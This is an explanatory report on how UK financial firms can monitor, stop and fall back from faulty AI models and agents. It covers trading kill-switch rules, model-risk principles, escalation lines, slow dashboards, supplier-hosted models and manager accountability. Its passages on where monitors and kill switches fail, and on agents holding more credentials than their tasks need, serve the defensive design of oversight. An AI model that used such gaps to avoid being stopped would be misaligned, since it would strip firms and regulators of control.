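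Switching to a fallback takes seconds if the replacement is already running alongside the model. It takes longer if staff have to take over, because the firm first has to find them. One fault can also disable both the model and its fallback. For example, simple fraud rules that read the same payee details as the model would have received the same blank fields.

To restore an earlier version, somebody has to work out that a recent change caused the problem. A wrong diagnosis can leave the fault in place or spread it, as it did at Knight Capital. The old version may need data in a format that the firm no longer produces. After a cyber attack, the firm may not trust its stored copies. The Paypers' *FCA, BoE, and PRA issue cyber resilience guidance* (2026) reports that UK regulators expect firms to be able to rebuild critical systems from scratch, without using backups that an attacker may have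 compromised.

An AI agent needs credentials, such as passwords or digital keys, to use other software. Cancelling one credential takes seconds, but withdrawing an agent's access comes last in the table because the agent may hold many credentials, and the firm has to find them all. Some software also lets an open session continue for a while after the firm cancels the credential that started it. If the agent shares a credential with another system, such as the bank's mobile app, cancelling it may stop that system too.

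In May 2026 cybersecurity agencies from the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia, Canada and New Zealand published guidance on AI agents. According to Mondaq's *Multi Agency Guidance On Securing Agentic AI Systems*, one of the guidance's five main categories of risk is giving an agent more access than its task requires. An agent with narrow access can do less damage, and a firm can cut it off with less disruption to everything else. According to The Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026), 80% of the 105 financial firms that fully answered a Bank of England and FCA survey published in October had deployed agents, mostly to support human decisions.

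### Why harm can continue after a stop

Switching off a model does not cancel the instructions it has already sent. In SS5/18, its supervisory statement on algorithmic trading, the PRA (2018) uses "latency" to mean the time between sending an instruction and the recipient starting to act on it. An exchange may fill an order before the firm's cancellation arrives. Many systems also pass work through queues, so a payment that a model releases at 2:00 may leave the bank at 2:05 even if the model stopped at 2:03, unless the stop also clears the queue.

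Some actions are final once they take effect. A completed share trade binds both sides, so the firm can only offset it with an opposite trade at the market price at that time. A UK bank transfer often arrives within seconds. The sending bank then needs the receiving bank's help to get the money back, and a fraudster may already have moved it. Borrowers can withdraw from most consumer loans within 14 days, but lenders have no matching right. An insurer can pay a wrongly refused claim later, though the customer may have spent weeks without a car.

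Stopping a model halfway through a task can itself cause a loss. Some trading strategies buy in one market and sell in another, so that a fall in price costs the firm little. If the firm stops the algorithm after it has bought but before it has sold, the firm is exposed to any fall. Similarly, an agent could be stopped after taking money out of a customer's savings account but before paying it into another account. *Frontier and agentic AI* (2026), a discussion paper from Dubai's financial regulator, the DFSA, includes completing unfinished work and reconciling the outcomes in its chapter on recovery. A firm can do this only if it has a record, kept outside the agent, of what the agent started and how far each task got.

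### The rules for algorithmic trading

UK law is most specific about stopping where the model trades on financial markets. The main rules are in RTS 6, short for regulatory technical standard 6, an EU regulation that the UK kept when it left. The UK text is the FCA's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017). It covers investment firms that trade by algorithm, whether the algorithm follows a few fixed rules or uses machine learning. Four of its articles deal most directly with stopping:

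- Under Article 12, a firm must have kill functionality, meaning that it can immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders at any or all of the trading venues to which it connects. It must also be able to identify which algorithm, and which trader, desk or client, is responsible for each order.
- Under Article 14, it must be able to shut an algorithm down without creating disorderly trading. It needs another way to manage outstanding orders and positions, and has to test these arrangements every year.
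- Under Article 15, it must automatically block or cancel orders outside set prices, prevent unusually large orders and cap the number of messages it sends to a market. After a set number of repeated executions of a strategy, the system must disable itself until a designated member of staff turns it back on.
- Under Article 16, the trader in charge and an independent risk function must both monitor trading in real time. The monitoring system must raise an alert within five seconds of the event concerned.

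Identifying the source of each order lets a firm stop trading more selectively. A firm that can't tell which algorithm sent an order may have to cancel everything, including clients' orders and trades that protect it against losses. Article 15 also prohibits a firm from submitting an order that its controls have blocked unless the circumstances are exceptional, the override is for a specific trade, the risk function has verified it, and a designated person has authorised it.

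The five-second limit covers only the alert, which is part of the detection stage. The firm must then act "as soon as possible", with no specific time limit. An alert also requires the firm to have told the system what to look for. The regulation allows far longer for alerts about signs of market manipulation, which the surveillance system must be able to produce by the start of the next trading day, or by the end of that day if the process is partly manual.

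A firm must also periodically test how it contacts monitoring staff, including outside trading hours, so that people with enough authority can reach each other in an emergency. Once a year, it must test its trading systems and controls at twice the highest volumes of the previous six months. The volume test matters because a malfunctioning algorithm may send so many orders that it slows down the systems meant to stop it.

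The PRA's expectations in SS5/18 add to these rules for the firms it supervises and also cover algorithmic trading in unregulated instruments, such as currencies for immediate delivery. The PRA expects firms to have both manual and automated kill switches and to require a person to restart trading. Firms should decide in advance what happens to outstanding orders when a switch is used. They should also check periodically whether the switches work and how quickly. The PRA gives no maximum time, so each firm has to judge whether its switches work fast enough, for example by comparing the time they take with the harm window.

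The PRA also expects a firm to keep a list of its controls that shows whether each one only sends an alert or changes what the algorithm does. Such a list would have shown that Knight's position limit could not block orders. A named senior manager's statement of responsibilities should include algorithmic trading, and someone needs to be responsible for the kill switches.

These requirements have changed very little. In the FCA's text of June 2026, Article 9, on the annual self-assessment, was the only article in the resilience chapter dated after January 2021. The FCA last updated it in October 2025. The paragraphs of SS5/18 all date from June 2018.

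It is harder to find out how well firms comply. The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (August 2025) covered ten firms that trade with their own money. All ten had adequate pre-trade controls, and many ran the checks on an internal server so that an order that breached a limit could not leave the firm. But some firms had not clearly defined or documented who owned the controls. Firms that used other companies' algorithms relied on those companies' simulation testing, and some did not properly understand how the algorithms had been developed.

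The FCA based its review on the firms' self-assessments and supporting documents, followed by a data request and meetings. It published no finding on kill functionality, so the review is better evidence that firms have limits than that they can stop an algorithm quickly. The FCA confirmed in *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025), a reply to a freedom-of-information request, that it had required attestations from two firms to make sure they improved. An attestation is a formal commitment, normally signed by someone senior.

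### Lending, claims and payments

RTS 6 and SS5/18 do not apply to models that approve loans, settle insurance claims or screen payments. No other UK rule appears to require kill functionality for those models in similar detail. A regulator would have to base any duty to stop them on broader requirements, such as adequate systems and controls, operational resilience and a senior manager's effective control of the business.

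Some narrower provisions help with individual decisions. UK payment law lets a bank delay an outgoing payment for up to four business days if it has reasonable grounds to suspect fraud in that payment. A broken screening model would not in itself give the bank grounds to suspect every payment. Data protection law gives people a right to human intervention in significant decisions a machine has made about them. An applicant may get one refusal overturned this way while the model goes on refusing other applicants.

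Jessica Rusu, the FCA's chief data, information and intelligence officer, said in a speech in October 2026 that firms must stress-test their AI systems and plan for failure, The Legal 500 reports. The FCA released *AI in financial services* (2026), a collection of good and poor practice, at the same time. Planning for a model's failure seems to require a way to stop it, but the FCA has not told firms how quickly they must be able to do so.

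Trading arguably warrants different treatment, because a faulty trading algorithm can disrupt prices for everyone else, while a faulty lending model usually harms one lender and its customers, and too slowly for a five-second alert to add much. But several of the trading rules would be easy to apply to lending. A lender could record which version of a model made each decision, cap the number of loans it approves in a day, require a person to restart the model after a halt, and time its shutdown drills. A loan offer that the customer has not yet accepted would be the nearest equivalent to an unexecuted order, and the lender may still be able to withdraw it.

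### What a stop costs

When a firm halts a trading algorithm, it loses the trades it would have made and may have positions to manage. Halting a model that customers depend on can interrupt a service they need that day. Under the operational resilience rules, banks, insurers and many other firms must identify their important business services and set an impact tolerance for each, which is the maximum disruption they judge tolerable. They must be able to stay within that tolerance during severe but plausible disruptions, including those they cause by switching something off.

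The payment-screening example, again with invented figures, shows how quickly this can become a problem. The model makes 2,000 decisions an hour. If the bank switches it off and releases every payment unchecked, fraudsters benefit and the bank may breach its financial crime duties. If it instead sends every payment to 50 reviewers who can each check 12 an hour, they clear 600 an hour and the queue grows by 1,400. If the bank has set a limit of 10,000 delayed payments, the queue passes it after about seven hours, whereas the fault would take nearly 17 hours to reach the bank's loss limit.

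Many firms express an impact tolerance only as a length of time. A 24-hour tolerance, for example, would have hidden this problem, because the bank would have seemed to have most of a day left. Regulation Tomorrow (2025), a blog on financial regulation, reports that in October 2025 UK regulators said the most mature firms also consider the value and volume of what a disruption affects.

A better fallback would use simple rules to pick out the riskiest tenth of payments, about 200 an hour, and send only those to staff, which seventeen reviewers could handle. If the rules and the reviewers together get 3% of decisions wrong, compared with 2% for a healthy model, the bank makes 20 extra errors an hour, at a cost of £3,000. That is half the hourly cost of leaving the faulty model on, and at that rate losses would reach the limit in about 33 hours. Losses from before the switch count towards the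 same limit, so the bank would have somewhat less time to repair the model.

The plan may work at noon but fail at night. If only five reviewers are on duty, they can check 60 payments an hour, and the queue grows by 140 an hour even with the rules-based fallback. The bank would discover this only by testing the fallback at night, or at least by calculating the queue using the night rota. It could also stop the model for only some payments, for example by sending only those to new payees for review.

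Managers may leave a faulty model running if they expect that shutting it down would stop a critical service. In *Who Is Authorized to Shut Off the Bank's AI?*, Duffus and May (2026) argue that in this case a kill switch "exists only on paper", and that a firm needs a tested fallback before it can rely on the switch. They work for Wolters Kluwer, which sells compliance products to banks, and write about the United States. In a Wolters Kluwer survey of 230 US banking professionals, about 72% named either kill-switch protocols or reporting AI failures to regulators as the area where they felt least prepared. This figure combines two answers and reflects how people felt, so it doesn't measure how many banks lack a working kill switch.

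A similar problem arises in cyber security, where a firm under attack may have to take systems offline or cancel credentials that its own services use. Those steps can themselves push an important service past its impact tolerance, as A&O Shearman's *Proposed Financial Services Cyber And AI Guidance* (2026) points out. On 19 November 2026 the UK's FCA, PRA and Bank of England published draft guidance on cyber risk, with comments due by 26 February 2027. Under the draft, firms should be clear about who can make decisions during an incident, even when information is incomplete or changing. They should also assess, document and oversee the risks of steps such as taking core systems offline.

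A&O Shearman advises firms to settle in advance who may authorise a step that could breach a tolerance, how fast they can decide out of hours, and when to tell the board. The draft is about cyber incidents, but a firm could use the same arrangements for a model that fails without an attacker. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *UK Regulators Sharpen Expectations For Firms On Cyber Risk And Resilience* (2026) says the draft would create no new rules, though the regulators expect it to make firms review their arrangements and fix any gaps. A separate paper on cyber risks relating to AI, published the same day, sets no supervisory expectations.

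Under FCA guidance on the operational resilience rules, a firm should generally not stay within an impact tolerance if doing so would increase the risk of harm to its clients. A bank that stops payments for a few hours because its screening has failed could rely on this guidance. Its position would be weaker if the stop lasted for days because nobody had prepared a fallback.

Reporting rules should not deter firms from practising how to stop a model. New rules on incident reporting take effect on 18 March 2027, and Mondaq's *Operational Resilience* explains that firms need not report a routine, controlled outage unless it goes wrong and the impact crosses a reporting threshold. A bank can therefore switch a live model to its fallback, time the change and report nothing if all goes well. An emergency stop that disrupts customers may be reportable. Most large firms would have 24 hours to notify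 the regulators after deciding that it is reportable, and payment service providers would have four hours.

### Models run by an outside supplier

Banks generally get their AI from other companies, as Duffus and May observe, and the power to take a system offline often lies with the supplier. How much a bank can stop by itself depends on whose system acts on the model's output. If the supplier's model returns a fraud score and the bank's own software decides whether to release the payment, the bank can stop sending requests, ignore the scores and switch to a fallback without asking the supplier. It can also apply its own limits to each payment, whatever the score.

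The bank has less control if the supplier's system also carries out the action. Suppose a supplier uses an AI agent to contact borrowers who are behind on their loans. The bank can stop sending the supplier new cases and cancel its access to customer records. But if the supplier has already copied the borrowers' details, only the supplier can stop the agent from contacting them. Only a supplier can restore an earlier version of a model it hosts, cancel tasks waiting on its own computers, or repair the fault.

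The contract with the supplier matters as much as the technology. Duffus and May recommend terms that require prompt notice of incidents and model changes, give the bank some visibility into the model and its data, and oblige the supplier to pass on complaints that suggest a problem with the AI. A bank would also want the right to order an immediate halt, with a contact who is available at night, and the right to keep using the previous version for some time after an update. Small firms may struggle to get such terms from a very large supplier. If they can't, they have more reason to keep the final step, such as releasing the payment or approving the loan, on their own systems.

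Regulators have already addressed part of this for trading algorithms. Under RTS 6, a firm may test in a supplier's environment but remains fully responsible for the testing, and the PRA expects firms to test algorithms from outside suppliers before using them. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer report that, under the draft cyber guidance, a firm and its senior management also remain accountable when they use suppliers of any kind.

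Sometimes an attack or fault at the supplier cuts off the model before the bank chooses to stop it, and the bank has to manage without it. According to A&O Shearman, a bank whose supplier is under attack must rely on information from that supplier to decide whether to cut the connection, and the supplier may be sending every customer the same holding statement. The bank also has to know how long its own services can run without the supplier. Under the draft guidance, firms should test whether their recovery arrangements still work when something they depend on is unavailable.

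If many banks use the same supplier, they may all need their fallbacks on the same day. The Financial Services and Markets Act 2023 created the critical third parties regime for suppliers whose failure could threaten financial stability. The Treasury designates these suppliers. The Bank of England, the PRA and the FCA can then make rules for the services they provide to financial firms and give the suppliers directions. The regulators' rules have been in force since 1 January 2025, but they bind only designated suppliers. Designation doesn't give a bank its own way to switch off a model, and the bank is still responsible for having a fallback.

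## Where responsibility maps and dashboards differ from the live system

A bank can name an owner for its payment-screening model, draw up an escalation line, set a loss threshold and record which version it has approved, and still have nobody who can stop the model when it fails. These controls are chart-based, meaning that they appear on a responsibilities map, an escalation diagram or a periodic dashboard, but the running system does not enforce them. Knight Capital's $2 million position limit was chart-based because it could not block an order.

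A responsibility map is good evidence of who was in charge, though it does not settle the legal question. An engineer who finds a fault at night can also use it to see whom to call. Problems start when a firm treats a map or dashboard as a way to stop harm without checking it against the live system.

### The named owner may be unable to stop the model

Suppose the bank's responsibility map names the head of payments as owner of the screening model. The model runs on the operations division's platform, and six engineers in that division hold the credentials needed to switch it off. They work from change requests, and any change to a live payment system needs two approvals, neither from the payments business. Like any other employee, the head of payments can only request a stop.

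The bank needs somebody on duty who has both access to the live system and the authority to stop it, or two people who can reach each other within minutes. It is usually better for a manager with that authority to ring an engineer than to hold a password, because giving executives passwords to live systems would make the bank easier to attack. An engineer who lacks the authority may hesitate for an hour, because stopping the bank's payments by mistake could end a career.

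Evidence on how often owners lack these powers is indirect. ITPro's *UK tech leaders are implementing AI faster than related governance* describes an IBM survey of 1,667 senior AI leaders in all industries, 100 of them in the UK. In the UK group, 16% reported full authority over AI investment decisions. Worldwide, the fifth of leaders with the best results from AI projects were almost four times as likely as the others to be able to adjust or pause a running system without major disruption. Budget authority does not include the power to stop a system, but a named owner who lacks control of the budget may well lack that power too.

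An unannounced, timed shutdown drill would show where the responsibility map and dashboard differ from the live system. Someone outside the team, perhaps an internal auditor, picks the moment, tells the named owner that the model has to stop, and times how long it takes until every copy has stopped acting and the fallback is working. The auditor also records when the owner reached a person who could act, when that person agreed to do it, and how many payments the model released in the meantime. If the team knows the date in advance, it will have the right engineer ready, and the bank will learn only its best possible time. It would be sensible to rehearse on a test copy first and to limit the first live drill to a small share of payments. If the drill starts with a call to the owner, the bank has to add detection time to get its full stop time.

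### The escalation line may assume that people are awake and agree

An escalation line might run from the night analyst to a team leader, then the head of fraud, and then the chief operations officer and the chief risk officer, who must decide together. If each of the four people above the analyst has an 80% chance of answering the phone within 15 minutes at 3 a.m., the chance that all four do so is 0.8⁴, or 41%. Giving each of them a deputy who is just as easy to reach raises the chance of reaching someone in every role to 85%. Both figures assume that one person's failure to answer is unrelated to another's, which would not hold during a network failure or when several of them are at the same event.

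The managers who answer an alert may disagree about whether to stop the model. The chief operations officer may worry that stopping it will delay customers' wages, while the chief risk officer may be more concerned about money going to fraudsters. Escalation diagrams that end with two names rarely include a rule for resolving such a disagreement. The model keeps running while the managers argue, just as it would if they had decided not to stop it. A bank can change this by programming the model to halt after an alert unless somebody confirms within, say, 20 minutes that it should continue. The bank would then have to accept that some false alarms will stop payments at night because nobody is awake to respond.

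The FCA found this year that some firms had no clear route for escalating problems with AI tools, according to National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* (2026). Firms that have mapped a clear route may have designed it for slower events. Citing recent incidents, A&O Shearman reports that attacks by AI agents can reach their objective far sooner than response plans used to assume.

To test the line, the bank can ring it without warning early on a Sunday and present an incomplete case in which held payments have fallen by 60% in an hour and nobody knows why. The callers should ask for a decision and time how long it takes to get one. Asking people only to confirm receipt would miss the delay caused by doubt. Firms that trade by algorithm already have to test whether they can reach their monitoring staff out of hours, and a lender or insurer could do the same cheaply.

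### The dashboard may run on a slower cycle than the harm

A lender's credit committee might meet monthly and review figures that staff finish two weeks after each month ends. A fault that begins on the first of the month would then reach the committee about six weeks later. Weekly meetings would not necessarily help, because the committee would still need enough checked cases to tell a fault from bad luck.

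In the payment-screening example, a fault doubles the model's error rate from 2% to 4%, which costs the bank £6,000 an hour. The earlier calculation allowed 14 hours to detect the fault. Now suppose the bank relies on staff who check a random sample of 50 files a week and report the error rate on a dashboard.

The bank has to choose how many false alarms and how many missed faults it will accept. Suppose it allows a 5% chance of an alarm when the model is healthy and wants a 90% chance of an alarm when the error rate has risen to 4%. Statisticians call this a one-sided 5% test with 90% power. The standard approximation for the number of cases, n, is

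n = [z₁√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + z₂√(p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₁ − p₀)²

Here p₀ is the normal error rate, 0.02, and p₁ is the faulty rate, 0.04. The normal distribution gives z₁ = 1.645 for a 5% chance of a false alarm and z₂ = 1.282 for a 90% chance of detecting the fault. The two square roots are 0.140 and 0.196, so the numerator is (0.230 + 0.251)², or about 0.232. Dividing by 0.02² gives about 580 cases. In a sample of that size, a healthy model makes about 12 errors and the faulty one about 23, and the bank would raise the alarm at 18.

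How quickly the bank reaches 580 depends on how fast it learns whether each decision was right:

| Cases checked | Time to reach 580 | Extra cost by then |
|---|---|---|
| 50 a week | 12 weeks | £12.1 million |
| 500 a week | 8 days | £1.2 million |
| 55 an hour | 10.5 hours | £63,000 |
| Every decision, with the outcome known at once | 17 minutes | £1,700 |

If the bank checked 50 files a week, it would lose about 120 times its £100,000 limit before the dashboard gave a reliable signal. Escalating the problem, deciding what to do and switching off the model take another six hours. To stay within the limit, the bank would therefore need to check about 55 files an hour, day and night, which is more than it now checks in a week. If each check took as long as reviewing a held payment, it would need five people on duty at all times.

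In reality the bank would probably find out sooner, because the fault would cause some 80,000 extra errors in 12 weeks and many affected customers would complain. The calculated delay applies to a bank that relies on the dashboard alone, which is closer to the position of a bank that fails to check payments for money laundering.

A smaller fault takes far longer to find. The bank needs about 7,400 files to detect a rise from 2% to 2.5%, which takes almost three years at 50 files a week. At £1,500 an hour, the extra cost by then is about £37 million.

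The 17 minutes in the last row is unrealistic for two reasons, the first of which is false alarms. One in 20 tests of a healthy model raises a false alarm, so a bank that ran the test every 17 minutes would get one about every six hours. Cutting the rate to one test in a thousand would require about 1,170 cases, or 35 minutes of decisions, and would still produce a false alarm every three or four weeks.

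The other reason is that the bank rarely learns the true outcome straight away. If the model holds a genuine payment, a reviewer can ring the customer and settle the matter the same day. But a fraudulent payment that the model releases looks like any other until the customer notices, which may take days, or months if they believe they are paying into an investment scheme. The bank then has to investigate the claim. A lender has to wait for missed repayments, and an insurer that suspects a fraudulent claim may have to wait for a court ruling.

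Checking files early does not solve this. If half of the errors are not yet visible when staff check the files, the rise from 2% to 4% will appear as a rise from 1% to 2%. The bank then needs about 1,180 cases to detect it, roughly twice as many, which takes 24 weeks instead of 12. If staff instead wait a month before checking each file, their figures are more accurate but a month older.

Late detection also happens outside finance. In a 2026 incident involving a portal for Medicare, a public health insurance scheme, the access took place in June but was not discovered until August, and notification followed in September. The developer was not under the SMCR, so the case shows how long detection can take but not how the UK rules would treat a manager.

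Few banks seem to continuously watch the signs that change sooner, such as a model's inputs and scores. IT-Online's *Banks expect to hand decisions to AI* (2026) describes a survey of 300 banking leaders in 31 countries, in which only 19% had real-time monitoring for drift, a gradual change in a model's data or performance, and 42% lacked defined kill switches. SAS and Microsoft, which sell software for this kind of work, took part in the research, and the results do not show British banks separately.

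To test a dashboard, the bank can plant a known fault in a copy of the system and time how long the dashboard takes to show it. It can also run 600 old payments with known outcomes through the model every night, which takes about 18 minutes at the model's normal speed. The nightly run would catch a change in the model, but not a new kind of fraud, because the payments are old. It would catch a broken data feed only if the old payments travel through the same feed.

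### The approved model may no longer be the one running

A firm usually approves a particular version of a model for a particular use. By the time something goes wrong, the model in service may differ in any of three ways from what the firm approved.

Conditions may have changed since the model was built. A lending model that learned from borrowers with low mortgage rates may misjudge people whose payments have since doubled, even if its code has not changed. A supplier may also have changed the model but kept its name. For example, a bank might approve a supplier's claims assistant in March after testing it on 2,000 old claims, and by June the assistant could be running on a newer language model that nobody at the bank has tested. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record that members of the consortium, an industry group that the Bank and the FCA chair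 jointly, discussed how little control firms have over such updates, which often come at short notice.

New connections are the easiest of the three to overlook, because the model itself works as before. Suppose the bank approved its screening model to rank payments for human review. Six months later, another team starts using the same scores to release low-risk business payments automatically. An error that used to move a payment down the review queue now sends the money out. The bank's records still describe the model as a tool that helps reviewers, so anyone who estimated its harm window from that entry would get the wrong answer.

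Each kind of change needs its own test. For software that the bank runs itself, an engineer can compare the running file's digital fingerprint with the approved file's, which takes seconds and shows any alteration. The bank cannot do this for a model on a supplier's computers, but it can send the model the same questions every day and look for changes in the answers. To find new connections, the bank can list every system that called the model in the past month and compare the list with the approved uses. Drift leaves the file, the answers and the connections unchanged, so the bank has to compare current customers and payments with those in the data it used for testing. The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026) notes that some firms had not adapted their monitoring as their systems changed.

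All of these tests start from a list of approved models, which may be incomplete. In the survey that IT-Online describes, 92% of respondents said that at least one large language model at their institution had been developed or was operating outside formal governance. Such a model may have no named owner.

### What the PRA's model risk principles cover

The PRA's *SS1/23* (2023), which took effect on 17 May 2024, is the UK regulators' fullest statement on keeping track of models. Its five principles cover identifying and classifying models, governance, development and use, independent validation, and measures to reduce model risk. As a supervisory statement, it sets out what the PRA expects but does not itself create rules.

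SS1/23 applies to UK banks, building societies and PRA-designated investment firms that have permission to use their own models to calculate how much capital they need. The limit seems to apply to the type of firm, not the type of model. *Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) SS1/23*, a blog post on the website of the trade body UK Finance, reports that technical officers at the Bank of England said the principles reach beyond capital models. On that reading, a payment-screening model is covered at a large bank with the permission but not at a small lender without it. The statement does not apply to insurers or to firms that only the FCA supervises.

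Three of its expectations bear on chart-based controls:

- **Inventory.** A firm should keep a complete list of its models, with each one's purpose, limitations and validation findings. The entry should compare the intended use with the actual use.
- **Monitoring.** A firm should check each model's performance over time against limits it has set, and act when the model falls outside them. Riskier models call for closer attention. The firm also has to monitor models it buys from suppliers.
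- **A responsible senior manager.** A firm should give overall responsibility for its model risk framework to the holder of the most suitable senior management function, a point on which the PRA had consulted in 2022, as the PRA's *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023) recounts.

These expectations best address cases where the model running is no longer the one that was approved. A bank that compared intended with actual use often enough would find that the team was releasing business payments automatically. How well the expectations work also depends on what counts as the model. According to the Bank of England's minutes, members of the consortium discussed how SS1/23 applies to the parts of a generative AI system, including its prompts (the written instructions it receives) and the layer that retrieves documents for it. If the inventory lists only the underlying language model,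 somebody could change how the system treats customers by rewriting the prompt, and the inventory entry would stay the same.

SS1/23 calls for monitoring but lets the firm decide how often to do it, and does not tie that frequency to the harm window. A bank that checks 50 files a week could have a monitoring programme with thresholds, reports and minutes, and still need 12 weeks to notice that errors had doubled.

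The senior manager who answers for the framework, who at many banks will be the chief risk officer, need not be able to stop any particular model. SS1/23 also does not require a firm to show that a model's owner has access to an off switch, or that the people on an escalation line can agree at night to stop the model. The PRA's statement on algorithmic trading partly fills this gap, but only for trading.

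Firms seem comfortable with SS1/23 for now. The Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) reports that several participants at three roundtables in late 2025 called it a pragmatic help in adopting AI. But several also thought that traditional validation, which concentrates on how a model turns inputs into outputs, would become unsustainable as agents spread. They wanted more emphasis on testing, monitoring and limiting what the whole system does. That would shift attention from a model's documentation to its behaviour, but would not by itself give anyone the authority to switch the model off.

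### What firms reported in October 2026

The best evidence on how UK firms oversee their AI is the Bank of England's survey with the FCA, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services*, published on 26 October 2026. Of the 196 respondents, 105 completed the full version, and most of the detailed figures are based on their answers.

The Bank and the FCA's survey covers only firms that volunteered. Burges Salmon's *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services* (2026) invited firms to take part before the survey closed on 31 July. The share of respondents using AI rose from 75% in 2024 to 86%, but part of that rise may not be real, because some questions changed and a different group of firms replied. The results show what those firms reported about themselves and may not represent the whole sector.

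DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) gives the breakdown for AI agents among the 105:

| What the agents may do | Firms that have deployed them |
|---|---|
| Support a human decision | 80% |
| Carry out actions within fixed rules | 46% |
| Act alone, except that some actions need human approval | 22% |
| Start and carry out actions with little human involvement at the time | 2% |

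A firm can appear in several rows, and 2% of the 105 firms is two firms. No more than 9% had, or expected to have within a year, agents that execute trades, start payments or approve outcomes for customers. On these figures, few firms have an agent that could do serious damage in minutes.

The 46% may matter more than the 2%, because low autonomy limits which actions a system can take but not how often it takes them. The payment-screening model also acts within a fixed rule, and it still released several thousand bad payments in a night.

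The firms were more likely to document their oversight of AI than to check the systems in use. DIGIT reports that 94% had firm-wide AI policies, principles or standards, while only around half reported each of ongoing monitoring, periodic system reviews and tests for data leakage. According to Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), 84% had a central governance or model-risk forum. Human approval and review before launch were also widespread. A firm can have these policies, forums and approvals without knowing whether the version it approved last month is the one in service.

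Most respondents reported formal accountability structures, usually with business leaders and executives responsible for AI systems and their outputs. Such responsibility may be spread thinly. In the previous survey, in 2024, 84% of firms had a person accountable for their AI framework, but most reported three or more accountable people or bodies, according to Lewis Silkin's *FCA and Bank of England release insights on use of AI* (2024). Having several owners can help if any one of them may stop the model, but if all of them have to agree, each additional owner slows the decision.

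The figures are weakest for third-party systems. Firms relied on deep technical understanding for 77% of the systems they built themselves and 24% of those from suppliers. Lewis Silkin's percentages could instead be shares of firms, but the contrast would be the same. Third-party systems made up 53% of the systems that firms rated highly material. For these, 81% relied on supplier assurances and contracts, which are controls only on paper unless the bank can check the supplier's model or cut it off.

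Percentages of firms are also a poor measure of how much AI is in use. The ten respondents with the most AI accounted for 43% of all the systems reported and 62% of the highly material ones. The share of important models that are well monitored may therefore be higher than the figure of around half implies if those ten monitor their systems well, and lower if they do not.

### When every local check passes and the outcome fails

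A bank could close all four gaps for each of its models and still miss a harm the models cause together, as de la Chica Rodríguez, Vera Díaz and Delgado Romero argue in *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory* (2026). They work at an AI lab at the Spanish bank Santander, and their September preprint combines a short proof with two simulations.

The proof concerns two groups of loan applicants who are equally likely to repay. One group has thin files, meaning little credit history, so any estimate of their creditworthiness is less certain. A cautious lending model deducts something for uncertainty:

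cautious score = estimated creditworthiness − λ × uncertainty

where λ is the model's degree of caution. Take an applicant from each group with an estimate of 0.5. In the simulation, uncertainty is 0.30 for ordinary files and 0.65 for thin ones, and λ starts at about 0.3. The cautious scores are then 0.41 and 0.305. If the pass mark is 0.35, an invented figure, the model approves the first applicant and refuses the second.

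The control on each model checks that two applicants with the same cautious score get the same decision, and every model passes every time. But thin-file applicants get lower cautious scores on average, so the lender approves a smaller share of them and may break a limit on the difference in approval rates between them and other applicants.

In the first simulation, 200 lending models grow more cautious in response to a shared signal about losses. The difference in approval rates rises from 0.05 to 0.41, eight times the simulation's limit, although no model violates its local check. When a monitor tracks the combined difference and restricts the most cautious models, the difference settles at 0.052.

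The result is sound but narrower than the title suggests. The proof would also work with a single model, because the local check never looks at approval rates. The failure comes from checking the wrong quantity, and having 200 models mainly makes it harder to see who should have checked the right one. The monitor succeeds partly because the design lets it read the true difference between the groups without delay or error. A real lender may not know which applicants belong to which group and, as with payments, might learn some facts late. The paper acknowledges most of these limits. Its models are formulas, not AI agents built on language models, and it says that the sizes of the effects will not carry over to real lending.

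The second simulation compares two early-warning alarms, one that counts forbidden actions and one that compares the whole mix of actions with the expected mix. The second alarm gives a median warning of 65 steps before a violation, against 12 for the first. However, the agents were set up to spend 70 steps rearranging their permitted actions before doing anything forbidden, so the length of the warning largely reflects that design choice.

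The idea is still useful to a bank that learns outcomes slowly, because the bank can compare the mix of actions without knowing which decisions were right. This comparison would have caught the problem on the night when blank payee details almost emptied the review queue. It could miss the rise in errors from 2% to 4% if the extra frauds released and the extra genuine payments held left the overall mix the same. The authors acknowledge this limitation.

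Their proposal to trace each collective outcome to a named human role fits the SMCR fairly well, because senior manager regimes already do this for other activities. If a bank organises its responsibilities map or inventory by model, it may have no line for its overall approval rate, and so no owner for it. Adding one would give the FCA someone to ask. But it would be another control that exists only on a chart unless that manager could also make all 200 models ease off or stop.

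## Reasonable steps when nobody could have stopped the harm in time

A manager who was asleep when a model failed may still have to answer for what they did or failed to do beforehand. But before a regulator can argue about whether the manager took reasonable steps, it has to establish that the firm broke a rule and that the manager was responsible for the activity concerned.

### Whether the firm broke a rule

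Harm to customers does not prove a breach, and neither does a loss above a limit the firm set for itself. Repeatedly ignoring a limit is more serious. SS28/15, the PRA's supervisory statement on individual accountability in banking (PRA, 2026), gives the example of a business unit that repeatedly exceeds its risk limits until a major loss puts the firm in breach of its capital requirements. The PRA would probably look first at executives such as the head of that unit and the chief risk officer. The duty applies even if a breach is not material, but the seriousness of the breach affects whether the PRA thinks action is appropriate.

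The manager can also dispute that there was a breach. Under section 6.2 of the FCA's enforcement manual, DEPP (*Deciding whether to take action*), a finding by the FCA's decisions committee, a court or a tribunal does not bind a manager who took no part in the proceedings. So even after a ruling that a bank's payment screening was inadequate, a chief operations officer who took no part could argue that the screening was sound and that a freak fault got past it.

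A breach of a rule on adequate controls may have begun when the model launched, but if the rule requires the bank to do something for each payment, the breach may have lasted only from one in the morning until seven. Even if the breach was that short, the manager's earlier conduct can still be questioned, because any step to avoid a breach occurring must be taken before the breach starts.

### Who was responsible for the activity

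The FCA looks at the manager's statement of responsibilities, the responsibilities map and how the firm worked in practice. It may use minutes, emails, interviews and telephone recordings to establish what the manager actually did. It also considers how the manager's responsibilities fitted with those of other managers. The PRA also treats this as a question of fact. If several managers were responsible, the PRA decides whether to pursue one, some or all of them.

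A business head is unlikely to avoid responsibility by blaming the technology department. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard argued in 2026 that a manager who uses an AI tool in their own area remains responsible, even though other managers are responsible for IT and overall risk.

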